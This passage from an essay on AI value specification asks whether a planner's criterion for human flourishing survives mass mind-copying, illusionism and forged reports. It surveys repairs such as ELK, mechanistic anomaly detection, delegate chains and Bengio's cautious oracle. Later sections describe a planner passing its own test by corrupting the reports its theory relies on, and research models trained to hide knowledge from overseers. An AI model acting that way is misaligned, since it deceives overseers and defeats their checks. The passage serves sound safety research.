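The copying destroys 40% of the expected value. This is below both thresholds that Greaves considers, 50% and 90%, so her definition does not count it as an existential catastrophe, even though there is a 40% chance that nobody is left. One theory implies no loss and the other implies total loss, so averaging them gives a moderate loss that neither theory predicts. If the planner instead followed whichever theory was more probable, it would find no loss.

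The planner might even prefer to copy everyone. Suppose the computers could hold 20 billion copies, each with as good a life as people have in A. U would then be worth 200 if functionalism is true, and its expected value would be 120. At these probabilities, a planner that maximised expected value would accept a 40% chance of ending all human experience if the computers could hold more than about 16.7 billion copies.

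When people take large gambles in other areas, they usually find out whether they have won. Here, both theories predict the same programs and the same census, so, as with the vats, no observation could change the odds. A copy asked whether the procedure worked will say that it is obviously conscious, whether or not that is true.

### Whether the copies would be humanity

Anyone applying a criterion that counts human experiences also has to determine whether the copies are human. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that writers on existential risk rarely specify who "we" are, and that the answer depends on what kind of thing a person is.

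According to *animalism*, each of us is a biological organism. A program isn't one, so discarding the bodies means human extinction, however happy the programs are. Animalists can widen the definition to include species that descend from ours, but this still excludes the copies. In one of Sauchelli's cases, a ruined environment forces people to replace everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Even a widened animalism implies that they have gone extinct, which many people who worry about existential risk would deny.

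On the *psychological approach*, a person is a mind, and survives if enough of their memories, intentions and character continue. This makes it easier to argue that people survive as their copies, but versions of the approach differ about what must connect a person's mental states over time. If the right causal chain is enough, the scan might provide it, but if the states have to occur in the same brain, everyone died when the machines discarded the bodies, and ten billion similar people replaced them. If memory is essential to survival, an event that erased everyone's memories could also end humanity without killing any organism, and a count of bodies would miss it.

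The table shows how the two questions combine for future U.

| | Copies count as human | Copies do not count as human |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism is true | 10 billion good human lives | No human lives, but 10 billion good lives of another kind |
| Integrated information theory is true | No experiences of the relevant kind | No experiences of the relevant kind |

Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that conscious copies count as human. The probability that U contains any human experience falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If only human experience counts, the expected value is 30 and the loss is 70%, which is a catastrophe at the lower threshold. Ord's definition would probably avoid this result because it includes any new moral agents that humans create. Finneron-Burns would count the outcome as a loss because her definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture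 and flourishing. Sauchelli is not persuaded that people have good reason to care about the bodies themselves.

Someone who values people mainly for their capacity to experience will worry more about the bottom row of the table than about the right-hand column. In *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggests thinking of humans as *Homo experiens* instead of *Homo sapiens*. His example is his newborn daughter, who is valuable even though she will do very little for months. By the standard of experience, ten billion unconscious copies could run a brilliant civilisation and still have no value in themselves.

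### What makes an experience good or bad

Even with a correct theory of which systems are conscious, a planner wouldn't necessarily know how well those systems' lives were going. McClelland distinguishes consciousness from *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A self-driving car that consciously saw the road but felt nothing about it would neither suffer nor enjoy itself. The copies could also be conscious without feeling anything good or bad if the part of the brain that makes experiences pleasant or painful depended on something the scan left out.

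The part of the brain that produces experience may not be where researchers have mostly looked. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, describes two neuroscientists' argument that raw consciousness originates in the brainstem. Their evidence is that electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. If they are right, a project that copied the cortex carefully but only approximated the brainstem could preserve people's ability to converse while losing what made their lives worth living.

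The scores also depend on a theory of experience. Some patients who take morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. They are still suffering if pain is bad because of the sensation, but the drug has largely solved the problem if pain is bad because it bothers people. If a regime gave everyone in dictatorship D such a drug, their lives would stay at 3 on the first view but might rise above the threshold of 4 on the second.

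A larger revision could change the verdict on extinction. Schopenhauer held that pleasure is only relief from want. On this view, the best possible life scores 0, because it contains no unsatisfied want, and every ordinary life scores less. If the average in A were −3, its total would be −30 billion. Painless extinction would bring the total to 0, so a rule based on totals would count B as an improvement. Few people accept this account of pleasure, but it is a claim about the nature of experience, so an AI that became convinced of it could conclude that extinction is an improvement without changing its criterion.

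### If experience is an illusion

The philosopher Keith Frankish defends *illusionism* about consciousness. People who look at a tomato seem to be aware of a private inner quality of redness, which no description of neurons captures. Frankish argues that no such quality exists. On his account, the brain monitors its own activity with a simplified and misleading model, which makes its states seem to have this kind of quality. Illusionists accept that people see tomatoes, wince and ask for painkillers, but they deny that these events have the inner quality they seem to have. They want science to explain why people are so sure that the quality is there.

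The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so there cannot be an illusion of having experiences. Frankish answers that the illusion is a kind of mistaken judgement, which a brain can make without any inner quality. Many philosophers find this impossible to believe, because nothing seems more certain than that pain hurts. Illusionists will reply that their theory predicts such a strong conviction.

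If the criterion defines experiences by their inner quality, and illusionism is true, then e_T(w) is empty for every possible future, so A, B and D must get the same verdict. That verdict depends on how the rule treats an empty record. Every plan passes if the rule only excludes futures with agony, and all fail if it requires five billion good lives.

### Rescuing the value

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his general response to such discoveries in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. In his example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with only feeling warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and these people find nothing lovely in the thought of particles flying about.

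Yudkowsky thinks that people who valued heat, on learning that it is the motion of particles, would be mistaken to give up the value and grieve for a universe without heat. The discovery shows what warmth consists of, and warm water is still warm. By default, then, they should feel about the motion of particles as they felt about heat. We have no right to expect what we value to be a basic ingredient of physics.

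The right response would be different if these people had once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that this fluid was what they valued. When they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to the liking for warmth that they had before they adopted the false theory, and work out what it applies to. They shouldn't look for the most similar thing in physics, which might be electricity.

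Yudkowsky doesn't claim to prove any of this. Someone who has stopped caring about heat and someone who now values moving particles are both consistent. His argument is for people who are still confused and can ask themselves which of the two they would rather become. A planner with a fixed criterion doesn't have this confusion, so it would have no reason to correct whichever response its programmers had built in.

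*Giving up* on experience would mean keeping the criterion and accepting that no future is better than another. Even people who find illusionism convincing still give children anaesthetics, so this option is a poor account of what they value.

*Carrying the value over* works well for heat because there is one obvious candidate for what heat is. The motion of particles melts ice, passes from hot things to cold ones and makes fingers feel warm. Experience has at least two candidates, broadcasting and integration. They may always occur together in living people, in which case nobody has ever had to choose which to care about, but copying everyone would separate them.

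Arbital describes a similar complication, in which people valued both the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire, then learned that the two have nothing in common physically. They might decide to value both. Someone could likewise decide that broadcasting and integration each provide half the value of a life, so that U would keep 50 of A's 100. This 50 differs in kind from the expected value of 60, which is an average over two possibilities, in one of which everybody is gone. Someone who settles on 50 has decided what to care about, and no further fact is left to be uncertain of, whereas most people who wonder whether the copies are conscious think there is such a fact.

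Yudkowsky suggests imagining that you had grown up knowing the truth and that nobody had told you to be upset about it. Whatever you would then have valued is a good guide to the rescued value. This seems right for heat. But children who grew up among the copies would take for granted that copies have feelings, and children whose teachers all accepted integrated information theory would take for granted that the copies don't. So the test helps only once people already know which theory is true.

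If illusionism is true, the natural candidates are the brain states that make people wince, complain and believe that they are in pain. The copies have equivalent states, so on this approach U loses nothing. But defining the value too narrowly is risky. If pain mattered only because people judge that they are in pain, an implant that suppressed the judgement would remove the harm, even if the person still limped and couldn't sleep. An illusionist can avoid this by also counting pain's other effects, but someone has to decide which ones.

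*Going back* past a false theory looks promising if the theory of an inner essence is like the theory of caloric. Fleming compares consciousness to life. In the 19th century, many people thought living things must contain a special spark, the *élan vital*. Molecular biology made the spark unnecessary, but people still care whether a patient is alive. Similarly, they might stop believing in an inner essence and still care about a crying child.

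But by Yudkowsky's own rule, people can only go back past beliefs they have acquired, not past the way their minds represented things from the start. If introspection itself produces the illusion, as Frankish thinks, there may be no earlier and more innocent idea of experience to return to. Relying on untutored reactions would also make the criterion depend on appearances again, because people respond to faces, voices and pleas for help. The copies would have all of these, and a chatbot can produce some of them. Schneider, in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, points out that chatbots talk about inner lives because they learned from enormous amounts of human text about them.

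One commenter on the Arbital article objects that theories of heat keep changing while the feeling of heat stays the same, so the feeling is the fundamental thing. This is the original case for an experience-based criterion, and people did use the feeling to check the theory. Anyone who doubted that fast-moving particles were heat could put a hand in the water. Someone who wonders whether integrated circuits have feelings has no equivalent test, because a person can feel only their own feelings. Scientists have to rely on what other people tell them about theirs.

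### Theories built on reports

To find out which brain activity goes with experience, researchers need to know when people are having experiences, and they usually find out by asking them. In the 2025 test, participants didn't have to describe every picture. But Ferrante and colleagues still needed to show that people had been conscious of the pictures irrelevant to the task, so they ran a separate experiment that included a surprise memory test. Remembering a picture is good evidence of having seen it, but this evidence also comes from what participants say or signal.

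Brain scans can sometimes replace speech. About twenty years ago, Owen's team scanned a patient who was awake but showed no outward sign of awareness. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Highfield recounts that some patients later used the same method to answer yes-or-no questions. This success corrected a theory that had relied too heavily on outward behaviour. But the researchers could interpret the scans only because they could compare them with scans of people who were able to follow the instructions and say so.

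Such comparisons work only if the reports used to calibrate them are accurate. Suppose researchers scan 1,000 people, of whom 300 are in pain, and a pattern of brain activity called X appears only in those 300. If people report their pain honestly, the researchers will conclude that X indicates pain. Now suppose a regime has given all 300 an implant that suppresses complaints without reducing the pain. The researchers will find X in 300 people who report no pain and conclude that X is unrelated to pain. An experience-based criterion that uses their theory will then classify all 300 as comfortable.

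Unlike a census, an experience-based criterion can detect suffering when complaints are suppressed, but only if its theory of feeling was based on reports from people who were free to complain. If a planner keeps revising that theory to fit new data, corrupted reports will gradually corrupt the theory. A planner that could influence reports could also pass its own test without reducing anyone's suffering, by producing evidence for a theory on which people are not suffering.

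Partial corruption is easier to detect than a manipulation that affects everybody, because people's reports would differ. If the implant failed in 30 of the 300 people, researchers would see that some people with X were in agony while others claimed to feel fine. They might look for a difference between the groups and find the implant.

Some disagreements would remain even if every report were honest. In a 2019 paper on the "unfolding argument", Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that for any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a larger network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to integrated information theory, the network without feedback has a Φ of zero and is not conscious. But it would get the same results as the original on every test of behaviour, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm the difference.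 Defenders of the theory answer that researchers should test it on humans, whose reports normally match their experiences, and then extend it to other systems. That is a reasonable way to study brains, but in future U no human brains are left, and the only available reports come from the systems in dispute.

Scientists among the copies would presumably keep studying consciousness. They would find that ten billion subjects, running on hardware with almost no integration, all reported vivid experiences, and they would conclude that integrated information theory was wrong. They would have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion even if the theory were right and none of them were conscious.

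## Proposed repairs: causal history, outside judges and combined tests

A planner that predicted the copying would know more than the scientists among the copies, because its model would include the scans, the computers and the discarded bodies. It would also know about a forged census or a secret move into vats. The planner can distinguish these futures from good ones even though the criterion classes them together, so a natural repair is to let the criterion use more of what the planner knows.

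In the appendices to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues consider how far this could go if people asked the AI only fairly easy questions, an approach they call *narrow elicitation*. People must already understand the questions, and the answers must be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. "Is my brother alive?" is usually such a question. The AI doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases, but it must still answer correctly when something strange has happened. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center), Ajeya Cotra explained that if a robber stole a diamond with technology no human could understand, the AI should still report that the diamond was gone.

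Charlie Steiner, a commenter there, was less sure that such answers are simply facts about the world, because people's judgements depend on how they picture it. A planner searching through many futures may find the ones where the details of that picture affect the judgement.

### Asking why people look safe

Suppose the AI predicts that cameras will show healthy people going about their lives. The usual explanation is that these people have food and shelter, carry on living normally, and pass in front of working cameras. Christiano and colleagues list other explanations for the same pictures:

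- The recorded data doesn't come from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera is filming a moving picture of a person.
- Machines built to look like people are walking about.
- The people are real, but they are actors trained to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

In every case, somebody has to do extra work to keep the pictures looking ordinary, because a film that replaces a person could show anything.

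A causal-history test rejects any future in which the usual explanation for the pictures is false. The AI doesn't have to describe the true explanation, which we may not be able to understand. It could even attribute the pictures to chance, as long as it doesn't tell us that everything is normal.

This can work even if the AI's model contains none of our concepts. Christiano and colleagues adapt the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of a ship whose owners replace it plank by plank. Their AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. It should normally answer yes, because people explain why the chair looks the same by saying it is the same chair. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a perfect match, that explanation is false regardless of how philosophers define identity.

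The same reasoning applies to mass copying. A woman's copy talks as she did because a machine matched each step of the copy's program to her brain, so the usual explanation for such talk fails. The planner can reject this future without a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't learn whether the copying would have been good.

Some human concepts are too confused for this. In another case from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that bad air, or *miasma*, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way people explain such a cluster, the AI should probably say there was miasma. It shouldn't say so if a terrorist poisoned all ten. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count an error here as a serious failure, because the concept of miasma is too confused to give clear answers. If illusionists are right, the concept of an inner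 quality of experience may be just as confused, and there may be no clear answer to whether the copies have it.

The test also misses small interventions. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he answers 7. People expect no explanation beyond chance, so the AI may call it chance even if tiny machines in Bob's brain tipped the choice. If Bob names Paris as the capital of France, people assume he learned it. If a machine has taken over that part of his brain and produced the answer, that explanation is plainly false. So the test should detect an implant that does someone's thinking for them, but it may miss one that only influences it.

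### Making "the usual reason" exact

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this into a procedure. Researchers first collect cases in which they trust the pictures, and find an explanation of how the AI's internal calculations produce its predictions in those cases. For each new prediction, they check whether the same explanation applies, to detect when the AI has reached a familiar output in a different way.

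The trusted cases may include a few bad ones, so the researchers choose a small number ε that they think exceeds the share of bad cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good reasons. A new case passes only if every such set explains it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a million trusted cases, a person looks well the next day:

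| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing happened to them | 990,000 |
| Ordinary treatment worked | 9,900 |
| A rare operation worked | 90 |
| Someone faked the pictures | 10 |

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the researchers can leave out reasons that cover up to 100 cases. They can leave out the faking, so new fakes fail the test, but they can also leave out the rare operation, so patients who recover that way fail it too. Lowering ε to 1 in 20,000 solves this, because the operation then covers too many cases to leave out, while the faking can still be left out. No value of ε would help with a cure that nobody has used before, since it covers no cases.

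This is a serious problem if people want the AI to do anything new. In the same article's forum discussion, a commenter gave the example of a cancer cure, which can't work "for the normal reason" when no cancer cure has worked before. Paul Christiano (2022) replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but need not *stay healthy* for the normal reason.

The article suggests using more than one sensor to separate the two. Suppose a camera and a blood test both indicate that a patient is well. After ordinary treatment, the patient's health causes both results. The same is true after a new cure, although the health itself has a new cause. If someone faked both results, the plan to fake them caused both, and the patient's health played no part. The planner could therefore accept new causes of good health and still reject a new link between the two sensors. The Alignment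 Research Center thinks this is plausible but has mostly set it aside until it has a satisfactory definition of an explanation, which the whole approach needs.

It is also uncertain whether we can always tell different reasons apart. Christiano's example is a test for prime numbers that checks whether *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do rare composite numbers such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A small change to the test detects these. Christiano knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same output and no efficient method can distinguish them, but he has no proof that none exists. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, worried that the AI's concept of a stable object might match ours in every trusted case but fail in a new one, even though the AI's calculations followed the usual pattern throughout. Christiano doubts that this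 can happen and has asked for a concrete example.

### Judges who live somewhere else

Even a true account of what happened to people leaves open whether it was good for them. If the people affected have to decide, a planner can gain by making them easy to please. Christiano and colleagues would prevent this by having someone in one possible future judge another. Instead of K(w) = f(r(w)), the criterion becomes

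K(w) = j_h(d(w)),

where d(w) is an honest description of future w, h is a person who doesn't live in it, and j_h is that person's verdict. An implant that makes everyone in w content changes r(w). It doesn't change h, who learns about the implant from d(w).

Someone today is a poor judge of the distant future, because they may not understand what they are told about it. Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of delegates:

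1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Most contain people to whom I could hand over my decisions, such as myself tomorrow.
2. I ask what has happened to each of these people over the next 24 hours. If one version of me has eaten and another has missed a meal, I'd probably pick the first.
3. The person I pick then chooses a delegate in the same way. This person doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict their choice.
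4. The process repeats many times. If it goes well, each delegate is a little wiser than the last.
5. The final delegate judges the long-term results of what the AI could do today, and the AI picks the action that this delegate likes best.

Nobody in the chain has to judge anything far beyond their own understanding. This approach also deals with painless extinction, because people in other futures can object to it and a future in which everyone is dead has no delegates.

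The AI wouldn't need to know what people centuries from now will value. It could keep people safe, gather resources for them, and wait for them to decide. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI does this, and that we can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for us.

Small errors are the main danger. If each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going permanently wrong, the chance that the chain has gone wrong is 31% after ten years and 97% after a century. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk without AI, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is fair, but we can notice at least some of our mistakes as we live through them, whereas the AI would predict the whole sequence in advance.

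An outside judge also has their own values and biases. Status quo bias, for example, could turn a judge who has always lived in reality against the experience machine. Using an outside judge therefore prevents a planner from corrupting the verdict but doesn't ensure that the verdict is right.

### Discounting a rare conclusion

The chain could also fail because of a change that looks harmless. In an example from the same appendices, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips shows me a ten-second advertisement. Five years later I decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote my life to making them. I haven't missed any meals or been threatened, and I can find nothing wrong with how I made the decision. A causal-history test would probably not reveal a problem either, because people often change their minds for reasons they can't trace.

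Before I saw the advertisement, I could have seen any of a thousand others, and I wouldn't have cared which. So the AI can predict what I would think after each of them. If one version of me rates a world of paperclips at 10 out of 10 and the other 999 rate it at 0, the average is 0.01. The AI can therefore discount my conversion without anyone understanding how the advertisement worked. (The scale needs an upper limit, or one fanatical version of me could outweigh all the others.)

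The method depends on manipulation being rare among the futures it compares. If a regime controls every school and newspaper in all those futures, the average will be as corrupt as any single verdict. The AI also has to work out what would have happened if another agent had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a truthful AI could answer that question.

They also describe a case in which the rare conclusion is the right one. Suppose that most mixtures of gases slowly drive people mad, in a way no outsider would notice, and that ordinary air is one of the few exceptions. Averaging over all the mixtures would favour the conclusions people reach when mad. They propose giving more weight to conditions like those humans have adapted to. Favouring whatever would happen by default wouldn't be safe, because a manipulator may have arranged the default.

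Moral progress is harder to protect. A comfortable man in a slave-owning society might meet any one of a thousand strangers on a journey, only one of whom would persuade him that slavery is wrong. Averaging over these conversations discards that conclusion just as it discards the paperclips, and the air he breathes is the same in both cases. Someone would have to judge that he had heard a good argument and not a clever advertisement, and averaging was supposed to avoid the need for that judgement.

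### Treating doubt as a failure

All these methods work best when the questions have clear answers. Christiano and colleagues think that may be enough, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. On this view, a criterion could have three verdicts, "well", "not well" and, for the hard cases, "unclear". The planner would accept only futures in which people are clearly well.

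This helps in de Blanc's corridor, where two equally good maps disagreed about the middle square because each gave it a value close to one half. If the criterion treats every value between 0.05 and 0.95 as unclear, the planner avoids that square under both maps.

The rule would also keep the planner away from vats, copies and anything else that philosophers still argue about. But for the rule to work, the AI has to report that a case is unclear even when it looks clear to us. People who don't know they are in vats have no doubts about their situation, so a human simulator would report none.

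The drawback is that good things can be unclear too. During many heart operations, surgeons stop the patient's heart while a machine pumps and oxygenates the blood. A doctor in 1900 who heard that a patient had no heartbeat would have called her dead, or at best been unsure. A planner that acted on that doctor's doubts would have forbidden the operation.

The rule is sensible as a temporary measure, because people can learn more and shorten the list of unclear cases. If it were permanent, humanity could never make any change that people today find confusing. If more than 90% of the expected value of the future depends on such changes, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition.

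### Several tests at once

Another approach keeps the simple criteria and requires a future to pass all of them. Suppose a future must have at least five billion living human bodies, five billion lives at 4 or above, and a census in which five billion people report at least 4. Painless extinction fails the requirement for living bodies, and Dictatorship D with a forged census fails the requirement for lives at 4 or above.

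If each test missed a tenth of catastrophes and the misses were independent, only one catastrophe in a thousand would pass all three. But a planner searching for acceptable futures may find the ones that all three tests wrongly accept. In the example described earlier, everyone has a brain injury that leaves them as contented as infants. Their bodies are alive, they feel comfortable, and if someone teaches them to press a button marked "7", their census results are good too. The combined rule uses more information than any single test, but a catastrophe and a good future can still have the same results on all three. Combining the tests also rejects more good futures. If each test wrongly rejects a tenth of them, again independently, the three together reject about 27%.

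A planner could also combine theories. Mass copying is harmless if functionalism is true and fatal if integrated information theory is true, so a planner who averages the two theories may allow it. A more cautious planner would block any plan that is fatal under even one credible theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out when this gives a guarantee. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the evidence, and exactly one member is right. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of harm, the true risk can't exceed that estimate.

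Some theories on the committee are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues need a rule for which to ignore. They rank theories by their probability given the evidence. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Let P\* be the probability that the true theory had at the start. They prove that if α is less than δ × P\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the committee, so the committee's highest risk estimate is an upper limit on the real risk.

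Suppose functionalism has a probability of 0.59 and integrated information theory 0.4. The remaining 0.01 goes to a theory on which people die whenever they lose consciousness, so someone else wakes up after an anaesthetic. To have at least a 90% chance of keeping integrated information theory if it is true, we must set α below 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. At 0.03, the planner keeps the first two theories and blocks the copying. To protect the third theory to the same degree, we must set α below 0.001, and the planner then also blocks every operation under general anaesthetic.

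The guarantee is useful here because it doesn't require evidence to decide between the theories. Bengio and colleagues apply it to two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory. With a small enough α, the planner keeps both, so it can avoid the first act of tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm. After tampering, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory.

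They also tested the method on a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so profit conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games, the most cautious settings blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most of the rewards. The least cautious settings led to frequent explosions. Settings in between did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

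Caution across moral theories can rule out every option. A world of experience machines may be unacceptable on Nozick's view, and a world that permanently refuses them may be unacceptable to a utilitarian. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this deadlock by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. Their proposed system withholds an answer if giving it would make harm too much more likely than staying silent would. This works well when staying silent is fairly safe, but less well if humanity is already heading for disaster.

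Their system would also label its training data to distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". A census full of sevens would be evidence that people wrote 7, and the AI would have to estimate separately whether their lives deserved a 7. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But they have only specified what the labelling must achieve, not built it, and they assume that nobody has chosen the data to mislead the AI.

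### Five futures and one treatment

The table applies each repair on its own to five futures from earlier sections. The last column adds a dementia treatment that gradually replaces dying neurons with artificial ones. Suppose that patients and their families have thought about the treatment for years and still want it.

| Repair | Painless extinction | Forged reports | Voluntary shared machine | Secret envatting | Mass copying | Dementia treatment |
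|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Outside judges | Reject | Reject | Depends on their values | Probably reject | Depends on their theory of mind | Probably accept |
| Averaging the inhabitants' own verdicts | No verdicts to average | Rejects only if forgery is rare | Accepts if most similar futures lead people to choose it | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
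| Doubt as failure | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Bodies, experiences and reports together | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Any credible theory can block | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

These verdicts assume that the AI describes each future honestly. The combined test uses functionalism to decide who has experiences. The credible theories include integrated information theory and a strict version of Nozick's view.

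Three of the repairs reject all five futures, but they also reject the dementia treatment. Causal history rejects it because small computers now control some of the patients' neurons, which is the last item on Christiano and colleagues' list. The combined test accepts the treatment, but it rejects vats and copying only because the bodies are gone. If the machines left the brains in their bodies and connected them to the same simulation, the test would accept that too.

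Outside judges handle the treatment best because they can consider why people want it. They could also lift a ban imposed by a stricter rule, so a planner might block everything unclear at first and let the chain of delegates decide later what to allow. Christiano and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that AI should keep us safe and give us time to become wiser. The delay would harm patients with dementia. The planner would also have a reason to influence what people want on reflection, so averaging would still be needed to protect the judges.

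### How far AI systems can report what they know

Every repair except averaging relies on the AI to describe the future truthfully, and researchers have been working on how to get it to do so since the 2021 report. Christiano guessed then that there was about an even chance that a method could work in the worst case. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but that for each main family of proposals, its researchers could describe a case that would defeat it.

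One prize-winning idea was to penalise an AI whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. If a robber hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, a little faster each time, a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up between two frames, while a direct translator answers "stolen" throughout. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its memory but greatly changes what it believes about the world.

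Experiments with existing models look more encouraging. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to answer correctly unless the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and then to make systematic errors. The models produced Bob's answers by a consistent but unreliable method, so these answers were sometimes right, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could recover the correct answer when a model gave a wrong one, even on harder questions than those used to train the classifiers. Given one untruthful case and one truthful case, a detector of abnormal reasoning would rank the untruthful one as more suspicious 94% of the time.

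Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried many detectors on models of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the team concluded that high-stakes uses probably need better methods. One obstacle, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that researchers can't yet reliably separate a network into individual mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) approaches the problem by measuring whether a new input and a set of trusted examples depend on the same parts of what the model has learned.

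Other researchers try to train the model to disclose more information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal information the model holds. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

Extracting hidden knowledge from the early test models may have been too easy. An AI that wanted to hide something would probably do it only when nobody could check, and would resist attempts to extract the answer. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to behave this way. Their models answer properly when they judge that the overseer knows the answer and otherwise pretend not to know. The strongest one resists extraction much better than the earlier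 ones without losing the hidden knowledge, so it is a harder test for methods that succeeded on them.

Training an AI to be honest also has theoretical limits. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable. They prove that if evaluators make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible by the evaluators' standard will be dishonest, because it will repeat their mistakes. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some later, training that depends only on the AI's behaviour still can't guarantee an honest AI.

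The second result doesn't imply that a dishonest AI is likely, nor does it rule out methods that also examine the AI's internal workings, as the classifiers and detectors do. But Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean, without that assumption, for an AI to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in its model. Experience could be such a thing. An AI might predict every word and movement of ten billion people with a model in which nothing corresponds to how they feel, and training it to be honest wouldn't enable it to report their feelings.
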